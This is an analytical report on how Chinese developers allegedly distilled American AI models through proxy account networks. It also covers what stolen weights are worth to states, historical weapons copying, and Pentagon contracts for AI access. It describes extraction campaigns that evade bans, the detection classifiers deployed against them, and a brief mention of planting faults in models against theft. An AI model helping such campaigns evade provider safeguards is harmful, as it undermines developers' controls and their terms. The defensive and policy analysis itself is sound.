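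A student model acquires only some of its teacher's abilities. The copier can capture only those that its prompts draw out, and a student much smaller than its teacher may be unable to learn them all. Safeguards tend to be lost too, because a copier seeking cyber skills has no reason to collect refusals. The copier also depends on someone else to build the next teacher, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

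### The accusations of 2026

David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI made a similar allegation to Congress in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

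Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which need not look suspicious by itself, so Anthropic looked for near-identical prompts arriving from hundreds of accounts at the same time. It attributed the campaigns using network addresses and request metadata. It says this data led to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

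This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic holds the records and has published mainly its conclusions. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accused.

The White House made a similar accusation on 23 April in a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He named no company (Defense One, 2026) and conceded that the resulting models do not fully replicate the leading American ones (The Signal, *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology*, 2026).

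On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Among other examples, they said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's newer counts, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), are much larger than February's. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

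China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless the next day and said distillation was "a common practice" among AI companies worldwide, including American ones. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) also reports that the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The agencies had already accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique and were objecting to false accounts, evasion of regional bans and breach of the American companies' terms. The ministry's reported reply did not address those objections in any detail.

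Its charge of double standards is stronger. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and news organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. Distillation itself is not illegal, and breaking a company's terms of use is weaker grounds for alleging theft than copying secret files.

### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

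Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were, so any estimate of the text needs an assumption. At 2,000 tokens per answer, the three firms would have collected

$$16\times10^{6}\ \text{exchanges} \times 2{,}000\ \text{tokens} = 3.2\times10^{10}\ \text{tokens}$$

That is 32 billion tokens, or about 24 billion words at three-quarters of a word per token, enough to fill 240,000 long books. By comparison, DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The costs below assume $15 per million output tokens and ignore the charge for prompts, which can be large for long coding tasks.

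| Assumed length of an answer | Total text | Share of V3's training text | Cost of the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 tokens | 8 billion tokens | 0.05% | $120,000 |
| 2,000 tokens | 32 billion tokens | 0.2% | $480,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 160 billion tokens | 1.1% | $2.4 million |

Text copied from an existing model could replace only a small fraction of the data that gives a new model its general knowledge. The text is more valuable than that fraction suggests, because the copiers wanted worked examples of difficult tasks, and the Shanghai project managed with only 10,750 of them. Buying the examples also costs far less than building the model that produces them.

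### Blocking the copiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Some new customers can no longer edit the earlier reasoning in a conversation, and older, less protected models can no longer read traces from newer ones. Classifiers look for requests that try to draw out hidden reasoning, and Anthropic puts their false positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic also bans linked accounts faster, sometimes within two hours of a campaign starting.

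KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that the claimed 90 to 99% reduction in attacks is based on Anthropic's own measurements, without an independent audit. Anthropic counts the reasoning tokens extracted on its own platform, so a copier who moved to another American supplier would count as a reduction.

The defences have drawbacks for ordinary customers. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that AI companies must trade off preventing misuse against easy access to their products (written testimony, Toner 2026). The September advisory recommended that companies quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objected that wrongly suspected customers would get those answers too, with no way of knowing. Companies also cannot hide a model's full abilities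 from every buyer if they want to sell those abilities to millions of people.

### Is distillation the core?

The three agencies claimed that distillation forms "the core" of these companies' development strategy. If the reported volumes are right, the companies have put a lot of effort into it, and there is some evidence that restricting it has slowed them. Z.AI did not release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 as planned. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

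The same report shows that progress depends on much more than distillation. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses access to computing power abroad. Z.AI, while waiting, released a 750-billion-parameter model with a new design that it says matches the performance of models with two to three trillion. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

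DeepSeek is the hardest case for the agencies. The company credits V3's low cost to designing its algorithms, software and hardware use together. *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, explains that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run comes from 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data.

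The dates weaken their argument. According to the summary of the advisory in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 with the help of a distillation campaign against Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Grok 4 and several versions of GPT-4, among others. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when only the GPT-4 versions on that list were available. The rest could have helped with later updates, which DeepSeek issued under the same names, but they cannot explain the releases that alarmed investors in January 2025.

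Calling distillation "core" to how these firms build models is therefore probably too strong, on the public evidence. Distillation seems to matter most in the last stages of training, for reasoning, coding and tool use. Those stages account for much of what customers notice, but the underlying model still has to come from an ordinary training run.

### Rediscovery and the measured lag

Companies can also catch up without copying anything. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and kept its training method secret, but the release showed that long reasoning improved results. Four months later DeepSeek published a paper on R1 that described how reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could produce similar behaviour. Sacks and others suspected distillation, and some may have taken place, but the method in the paper works, and other laboratories soon used it. Researchers also carry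 ideas between employers. Wu Yonghui, for example, left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Open-weight releases give rivals a design to study and a starting point for further training, and American developers learn from Chinese releases too.

Researchers measure the combined effect of all these channels by counting the months between the best model reaching a score on some test and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed by about three months on average. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to eight months that December. Both estimates predate Anthropic's new defences and the largest campaigns it has described.

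The lag between released models can be much shorter than the lag between the models laboratories have. If an American company used a new model internally for three months before selling it, and a Chinese company released its own models at once, a measured lag of four months would mean a real lag of seven. Distillation also makes test scores less reliable, since a student model trained on answers to test-like problems can do better on the tests than in unfamiliar work. "Open-weight" is a rough stand-in for "Chinese", because some American companies publish weights and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

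None of these measurements shows how large the lag would be without distillation. A slowdown in Chinese releases in 2027 would not settle this either, because Anthropic's defences would be only one possible cause. Another would be a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

### A company's copy and a state's

If Alibaba distils Claude, Alibaba owns the student model and decides what to do with it. The Chinese government gains a more capable domestic industry, but it does not gain custody or control of the model unless it takes a further step. The agencies' reference to "awareness" is an inference about what officials knew, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed the campaigns.

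Chinese policy documents fit that reading. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial uses, and Reuters found no instruction to distil American models. Chinese and American officials discussed the practice in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials defended distillation as standard and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitment. Since then, according to one person familiar with the discussions, Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. They would have little need to ask if the government were running the campaigns.

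A state could still distil a model itself. It would need accounts with a foreign provider, a capable model to start from, and some chips, though far fewer than training a model from scratch takes. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* documents Chinese interest in doing this for the armed forces. A state may not need to distil a model if a company has already done so and published the weights. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI have all released open-weight models, which any government with enough chips, including the American one, can download and run on its own machines.

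## What a stolen or copied system is worth

A military that obtains the weights of a foreign frontier model can run it on its own machines, without the developer's usage rules, and use it for some work almost at once. It can translate intercepted messages, summarise captured documents, write software and search an enemy's programs for security holes, because these jobs need only text input and output. Sorting live radar data or planning supply routes also requires connections to military systems, which take much longer to build and test. How much work the model can do on the first day depends mostly on how many chips the military has.

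### Chips and copies

In theory, the one-terabyte model from the earlier example fits in the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on one server with eight H200 chips. But vLLM, a free program for running models, uses only 90% of that memory by default, or 1,015 gigabytes. The weights would leave 15 gigabytes to hold all users' conversations. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide to running Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, lists 16 H200s as the tested arrangement, so a government should count on at least two servers.

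Larger models need more hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which is too much for one H200 server. NVIDIA's deployment instructions, *Kimi-K3*, call for 32 H200 GPUs.

A published test gives some idea of what a larger cluster could do. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running Kimi K2 on 128 H200s, or 16 servers. Four servers read the prompts, and the other twelve wrote answers at a combined 288,000 tokens per second. Suppose each copy of the model writes 50 tokens per second, roughly what each user gets in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6*, a recipe for a later version. Then the cluster could run

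$$\frac{288{,}000\ \text{tokens per second}}{50\ \text{tokens per second per copy}} = 5{,}760\ \text{copies}$$

At the $2.30 per chip per hour that LMSYS assumed, renting the chips would cost about $2.6 million a year. The servers would draw at most 163 kilowatts, based on the 10.2 kilowatts per server listed in NVIDIA's *DGX H200*.

The true number would probably be lower. LMSYS measured total output with many requests running at once, and a server that gives each user 50 tokens per second usually produces fewer tokens in total. A vLLM test of a smaller DeepSeek model reached 2,200 tokens per second per H200, about a quarter below the LMSYS figure for each writing chip.

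Reading input also takes server capacity. Each request in the LMSYS test had 2,000 tokens to read and 100 to write. At that ratio, the four reading servers could keep only 224 copies busy, or about 780 if the operator moved ten of the writing servers to reading. Models that use tools on long tasks may read 30,000 to 50,000 tokens per request, though a server can skip some of this work by storing text it has already processed.

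A few hundred to a few thousand copies might serve an intelligence agency well, but they would be too few to help much across an army. The original developer would have vastly more, because a state that steals its rival's model does not get the rival's data centres. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a self-described speculative calculation from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI could deploy tens of millions of digital workers on a narrow set of tasks.

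### Software, tools and military data

A model with a conventional design runs on free software with little extra work. Kimi K3's design is unconventional, and LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how this affected SGLang, another free program for running models. Most of K3's layers overwrite their record of the conversation at every token, whereas earlier Kimi models only added to theirs. Much of the existing software relied on the older behaviour.

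The first working version of SGLang for K3 generated 44 tokens per second for a single user, and many improvements raised that to about 113. One particularly bad bug made the model's internal state slowly drift from what it should have been while the answers still looked correct.

The SGLang engineers worked with Moonshot and NVIDIA. The vLLM team also worked on K3 before the release, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), and previewed its software a week before the weights came out. A thief would have to do similar work in secret, without the developer's help, but could avoid most of it by also taking the laboratory's own serving code, which is tiny compared with the weights.

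The weights also come without the tools that the developer built around them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent for cyberattacks that outperforms the model inside it, because the surrounding software helps it recognise vulnerabilities and extra computing lets it scan many databases and test many exploits. A capable cyber command could write such software itself, and might know more about cyberattacks than the developer does, but a smaller service would get less from the same weights.

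Adapting the model to a new purpose can be quick. LMSYS trained a small add-on to K3's released weights for 12 hours and raised its score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. But few intelligence questions have answers that a computer can check, as competition problems do, so analysts with the right clearances would have to write and grade examples. That is slow, though the analysts would be using secret data that the developer never had.

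Building trust in the system might take the longest. Before a commander relies on a model, someone has to measure how often it is wrong on the commander's own problems. A government using a stolen model would also have to consider whether its developer had planted faults in it in case of theft.

### When running costs dominate

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that theft could become less valuable because of a change in how AI improves. Developers can make a model better by training it with more compute or by letting it use more compute on each problem, which Ord calls inference compute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considered what would happen if training compute stopped growing at about the level of GPT-4 while the inference compute spent on deployed models rose a hundredfold.

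A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold per year. The thief would still have to pay for the inference compute, by far the larger cost for anyone using the model on the scale of a leading company. In the example above, a hundredfold increase in inference compute would mean the 128 chips could do the work of only about 58 copies instead of 5,760.

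By October, Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) claimed only that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. It also added an exception for actors who want excellent results on a few tasks, such as learning how to make a chemical weapon. It said that these actors don't need to run the model at scale, and that more inference compute would bring more models up to the standard they require.

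The exception matters a great deal for states. An intelligence service looking for one unknown flaw in a rival's telephone network could use every chip it has for the search, and could spend more on it than any ordinary customer would.

Ord's premise is also only partly true so far. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which fits a plateau, but it expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop. For GPT-5, OpenAI had concentrated on later-stage training of a smaller model. The benefits of that training end up in the weights, so a thief gets them without repeating the training. Ord's argument about theft applies to inference compute used to answer customers' requests. He treats inference compute used to produce training data as a separate case with more ambiguous effects.

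The cost of running models is falling fast, too. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold per year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in cost would disappear in about 22 months. A thief would benefit less, because some of the fall comes from newer, more efficient models, and the thief has an old one.

Extra inference compute also supports Ord's conclusion in another way, because it improves the models that a state can get without stealing anything. The paper on non-model gains cites a technique that let a four-billion-parameter open-weight model match OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini. If such methods work widely, the gap between stolen and free models will narrow for anyone with spare chips.

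### How long the advantage lasts

A thief would usually have got a model of the same ability eventually, by training one, by distillation or by downloading an open-weight release. Theft therefore saves at most the delay that the thief would otherwise have faced:

$$\text{months gained} = \text{lag} - \text{age at theft} - \text{set-up time}$$

The lag here is the time between the developer finishing a model and the thief getting an equal one by other means. The table uses six months for the time between a model's release and the release of an equal open-weight model, the middle of the four to eight months that Britain's AI Security Institute measured in 2025. It also allows one month for set-up.

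| Model stolen | Lag | Age at theft | Set-up | Months gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released as soon as training ended, stolen two months later | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Released as soon as training ended, stolen five months later | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Kept in-house for three months, stolen as training ended | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Unreleased models are much better targets by this measure. The thief gets the developer's private head start as well as the public one, and theft is worth more because the thief can't buy access to the model or distil it instead. The difference may be even larger for finding security holes, since software companies could not yet have used the model to find and fix the same holes.

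*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), an essay by a former frontier laboratory engineer writing as jhallard, calls a copy that a government forces a company to hand over "a depreciating asset". Within three months it would fall behind the best closed models, and within a year perhaps behind what skilled hobbyists can run at home. A stolen copy would age in the same way. The essay says that many military uses can tolerate an older model, but that a small advantage grows quickly in cyberwarfare and scenario planning.

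A stolen system is worth more if the thief also has the training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that average rate, a state that acquired eight months of a rival's improvements in methods could train an equally good model with half the chips, and could use the methods again on the next model. The methods keep their value until other people discover them, which might take weeks or years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training on human ratings. Someone who had stolen that technique before it was published could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful.

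### The atomic bomb, the B-29 and the stealth fighter

States have stolen or copied many weapons, and these cases show how much a design helps a state that must still build the weapon itself. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a near copy in August 1949. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) reports that, on the best estimates, it could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, so the theft saved about two years.

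The stolen bomb design did not save the Soviet Union more time because the main obstacle was making plutonium. Soviet industry had to find and purify uranium and build a reactor, and the reactor did not start running until June 1948. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the project, also suspected that the intelligence might be a trick, so Soviet scientists checked it with their own experiments. In 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design.

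In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi explained part of the difficulty. They interviewed weapons designers and found that the work relied on judgement, such as how far a new design could safely depart from a proven one. Designers learned this over years from colleagues and tests, and could not write all of it down. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that most later nuclear powers took longer than the Manhattan Project to build a bomb, even though they knew it was possible. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but its first test still came almost six years after it decided to build a bomb in January 1947. This was partly because post-war Britain could spend only a fraction of what the United States had spent.

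The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber was a different case because the engineers had the aircraft itself. Three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and the government kept them. In 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to reproduce the aircraft. His engineers took one apart and measured the pieces. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses that did not match the American sheets, so the engineers had to recalculate how thick and strong each part should be.

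The Soviet copy of the B-29, the Tu-4, flew in 1947 and entered service in 1949. By 1951 Soviet-built jet fighters were shooting down B-29s over Korea, so the Tu-4 was already out of date as a bomber. But that October a Tu-4 dropped the first Soviet atomic bomb released from an aircraft. A weapon years behind the best can still give a state an ability it lacked. The formula for months gained leaves this out. A government with no good model of its own might gain a great deal from stealing one that its developer had already replaced.

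Modern aircraft have been harder to copy. Despite extensive Chinese espionage against American fighter programmes, China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, more than eleven years after the American F-22, and the early aircraft used Russian engines. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that the knowledge needed to build them is spread through large organisations, and an imitator needs a comparable industry before it can use what it steals. They contrast this with the years before 1914, when Germany quickly learned to build battleships like Britain's *Dreadnought*. Their claim that theft did not close the gap quickly still holds, although China now fits its own engines and has, by most estimates, built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s.

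Stealing an AI model differs from stealing a weapon design because a thief can run the weights as they are, but must build the weapon from blueprints. If Tupolev's engineers could have duplicated the three captured B-29s as easily as a file, the Soviet Union would have had a bomber fleet in 1944, limited only by its airfields, fuel and crews. A government that steals a model is similarly limited by its chips. Anyone judging by the history of the bomb and the stealth fighter would therefore greatly underestimate a thief's ability to run a stolen model.

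The comparison with jet engines is a better guide to building the next model. According to jhallard, laboratories have no reliable recipe. Training runs succeed or disappoint for reasons staff struggle to explain, and small groups of people make an outsized difference. jhallard cites Meta, which hired leading researchers from its competitors at enormous cost and, as of early 2026, had not returned to the front rank. But DeepSeek took only four months to follow OpenAI's o1, and Moonshot built K3 outside the American laboratories. The need for tacit knowledge seems to slow imitators less in AI than in jet engines, perhaps because anyone with enough chips can try an idea within days.

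### A model that can do AI research

The time argument is already slightly wrong to assume that the stolen model contributes nothing to its successor. Much of the daily work in a laboratory is programming, so a better coding model speeds up the people building the next one. The jhallard essay cites reports that xAI staff programmed with Claude until Anthropic cut them off. An xAI engineer could pay for the same help, but a state that stole an unreleased coding model would have it before its competitors' customers did.

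A model that could do AI research by itself would matter far more, because its weights would hold some of the know-how that Soviet scientists and Chinese engine makers had to acquire slowly. A state that stole such a model could use copies of it to develop the next version, but how much it gained would still depend on its chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an appendix to the 2025 scenario, projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute, and use 35% for the experiments those copies design. A thief with a small cluster could run fewer copies and, probably more important, would have far less capacity to test their ideas.

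Fast progress would also make a stolen copy obsolete sooner. In an intelligence explosion, even a month spent setting it up could leave the thief far behind. A model stolen on the day training ended would be worth far more than one stolen at release, and steady access would be worth much more than a single theft.

Most of this remains conditional. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye considered for Epoch AI whether AI could yet automate AI research and development, and answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

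## Buying access through contracts and licences

A government can usually buy access to the AI systems its own companies sell. Unlike stealing a model's weights, buying access gives the government the legal right to use the model, help from its developers and regular updates. The purchase seldom includes the weights, and almost never includes what the government would need to build the next model. How much a military gets depends on the contract, and in the United States those contracts start from rules written for ordinary software.

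### What the Pentagon gets when it buys software

A software purchase can include an executable program, its source code, and legal rights to use, change or share either. In American defence purchasing, those rights depend mainly on who paid to develop the software. *252.227-7014 Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), a standard contract clause, sets out three licences for software that is not an ordinary commercial product. *Subpart 227.72* of the Pentagon's procurement rules covers commercial products.

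| Licence | When it applies | What the government may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development | Use, change, copy and disclose the software for any purpose, and let others do the same |
| Government-purpose rights | The government and the contractor shared the cost | Anything inside government; outside it, only work for government purposes. The rights become unlimited, normally after five years |
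| Restricted rights | The contractor paid for everything, but the software is not a commercial product | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups, modify it for its own use, and show it to certain contractors |
| Commercial licence | The company sells the software to the public, or soon will | Whatever the company's licence allows |

Frontier models mostly belong in the last row. A version that a developer has tuned for government work probably does too, because the definition of commercial software covers products that need only minor modification. The Pentagon can't require the seller of a commercial product to hand over rights or technical information that other customers don't get, except for information about changes the government paid for. It can ask for more, but the company can charge for it or refuse.

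An agency with a right to source code may also not have the code itself, because it has to order the code as a separate item. Officials often don't, since it adds to the price and they may have nobody who could maintain it. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report from the auditors who work for Congress, found that weapons programmes do not always plan properly for the data rights they need. Cheaper substitutes suggested in the rules include a support contract, an agreement that lets the agency consult the code, and escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy and releases it under agreed conditions, such as the supplier's bankruptcy.

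These rules don't fit AI models well. The clause's definition of software covers source code, algorithms and formulae but does not mention weights. A weight file is a little like a database, which the clause excludes from software. An agency that wanted the weights would be wise to list them explicitly in the contract.

Suppose a company spends $2 billion of its own money on a model, and the Pentagon pays the full $50 million cost of a separate add-on trained on military data, about 2.4% of the total. The funding test applies to the smallest part of the software that can practicably be separated. The Pentagon could therefore have unlimited rights in the add-on but only a commercial licence to the model, which the add-on needs in order to work.

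The five-year period for shared-cost software also suits language models poorly. Under a contract signed in July 2026, the government's rights would become unlimited in July 2031. A language model would be far out of date by then, although a fighter aircraft would still be flying.

### The F-35's source code

Governments with far more leverage than an ordinary customer have failed to get source code. The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds and many allies fly. Britain was the only partner at the highest level of the programme, and the British company BAE Systems was the largest subcontractor. Britain wanted the aircraft's source code so that it could maintain and change its own jets without American permission, but did not get it.

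By December 2005 the dispute was so serious that some feared Britain would leave the programme, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* (2009). The two governments reached an agreement in August 2006, at the level of president and prime minister. *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young, Ito and colleagues, 2010) describes how the United States reopened the question in late 2009, when the official in charge of the programme's international affairs announced that no partner would receive the jet's software code, and "that includes everybody." An American facility would update the software and send new versions to everyone flying the jet. Moore and colleagues thought other countries would wonder what they could expect if the United States treated its closest ally this way.

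Hunt (2025), in *Access denied?*, reported that even Britain, Italy and Japan still lacked full access. According to Fakti.bg's *Computer brain! F-35 software can be jailbroken like an iPhone*, Israel is the only country that negotiated the right to install its own software on the F-35 and to operate it outside the American-run network that updates the other fleets. So a foreign buyer can sometimes get such rights if the seller's government is willing.

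European concern about this dependence later took the form of rumours that Washington could disable the jets remotely. The Pentagon denied it, and Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* quotes Belgium's defence chief as saying that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft." But a supplier that can withhold updates, mission data and spare parts doesn't need a remote switch. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, claimed that owners could "jailbreak" the aircraft like an iPhone. Thubron pointed out in *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"* that doing so would probably end future upgrades. One expert quoted by the UK Defence Journal thought the whole worry was overdone, since a mistake somewhere in nine million lines of code was at least as big a risk as a hostile administration.

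The American military has a similar problem with its own contractors. As recently as March 2025, the Pentagon did not own an illustrated parts breakdown of the F-35, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*. According to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025*, the programme office still lacks technical data it would need to repair the aircraft independently, because the contractors own the data.

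An AI model that runs on its developer's computers can stop working within seconds, whereas an F-35 would keep flying for a while without support.

### Four forms of supply

A military can buy a model in forms that leave it with very different amounts of control.

| Form | What the state holds | Who updates the model | Who can restrict it or switch it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial interface | An account | The vendor | The vendor, at once |
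| Classified cloud | Use of a copy inside a secure network that a cloud company operates | The vendor supplies new versions; the government and the cloud company let them in | The government and the cloud company; the vendor can withhold the next version |
| Weights on government hardware | Custody of the weight file | The vendor supplies new versions; the government installs them | The government; the vendor can end the licence but cannot easily reach the file |
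| Training code and staff | The means to build successors | The government | The government, for as long as the staff stay |

When a government uses a model through a commercial interface, the developer receives every question and returns the answer. The developer can filter requests, suspend an account or change the model overnight, unless the contract prevents this. Most withdrawals are routine. Anthropic, for example, promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which is short for an agency that has spent a year testing it. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that first offered its staff Google's Gemini for unclassified work. Google runs Gemini in a government version of its cloud, with stricter terms than the public gets, but Google keeps control of the model.

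A vendor can't directly control a copy of its model that runs in a classified cloud. Claude became available on classified networks in 2024 through Palantir, a defence software company, on machines that Amazon operates. Anthropic told a court in 2026 that it could not shut down or alter the model there, and that an update would need approval from both the government and Amazon. The vendor also can't normally see what officials ask the model, so it has little ability to check whether they follow its rules.

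The clearest public example of a model on government hardware is at Los Alamos. *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (Axios, 2025) reported on 30 January that OpenAI and Microsoft would put o1, or another of OpenAI's reasoning models, on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Researchers there and at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. By 28 August Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which described it as the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world.

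OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before that announcement, so the weapons laboratories were starting with a model the company had already replaced. Such delays are hard to avoid on a classified network, where someone has to bring in and check each new version. Even when a laboratory physically holds the model, the licence determines whether it may fine-tune the model, copy it to a second machine or show it to a contractor. A vendor could keep more control by encrypting the file and holding the key, though an agency would be unlikely to accept that for a system it needs in wartime.

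No American agency is publicly known to have bought a frontier developer's training code together with its staff, a purchase that would amount to buying most of the laboratory. Hiring staff costs less, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies already do some of it.

The Pentagon's best-known AI purchases were agreements to develop prototypes, which can lead to any of these forms. In June 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million. In July it awarded agreements with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bringing the combined maximum to $800 million. But the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, about 1% of the company's $200 million ceiling.

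OpenAI's and Anthropic's awards were "other transaction" agreements, a type of contract that Congress exempted from most procurement rules to attract companies that avoid defence work. The standard licences described above do not apply to these agreements automatically, so the government and the company negotiate rights from scratch. The government could use this freedom to ask for model weights, or the company could use it to offer fewer rights than the standard licences give.

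### The NSA and Mythos

Agencies do not announce most of what they buy. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June 2026 that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, presumably for later offensive operations. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability and given it to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software.

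These reports are second-hand and do not establish who hosts the model, what the agency pays or what limits Anthropic set. If the NSA sent its questions to Anthropic's servers, the company could in principle learn which Chinese systems the agency was examining. An intelligence service would probably insist on a copy inside its own network, where Anthropic would have to trust it to respect any limits.

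### From vendor policy to "any lawful use"

A contract also determines what the buyer may do with the model. By default, the Pentagon buys commercial software under the same licence as the public, unless that licence conflicts with procurement law or does not meet the user's needs. For an AI model, the licence normally includes a usage policy that the developer wrote and can change. OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase. Under such a policy, the developer decides which uses are allowed, and a military buyer that disagrees can only negotiate different terms or choose another supplier.

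Some vendors then made exceptions. In 2024 Anthropic began allowing selected agencies to use Claude for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence, while keeping other prohibitions. Each exception needs the agreement of both the government and the vendor.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Under that wording, a vendor cannot prohibit a use that the law permits. In practice the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful, because courts seldom see classified operations. The change led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop two of its usage limits.

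What counts as "lawful" can also change during a contract. A Pentagon directive sets many of the rules for American autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it without Congress. OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 allows "all lawful purposes," but the company said the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so that a later loosening would not apply. OpenAI also kept some practical control by supplying the model only through the cloud, running its own safety systems and involving its own security-cleared staff. A buyer with the model's weights on its own machines could remove most of those protections.

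A model trained to refuse certain requests may do so even if the contract allows them, and officials who can only use the model through an interface cannot retrain it.

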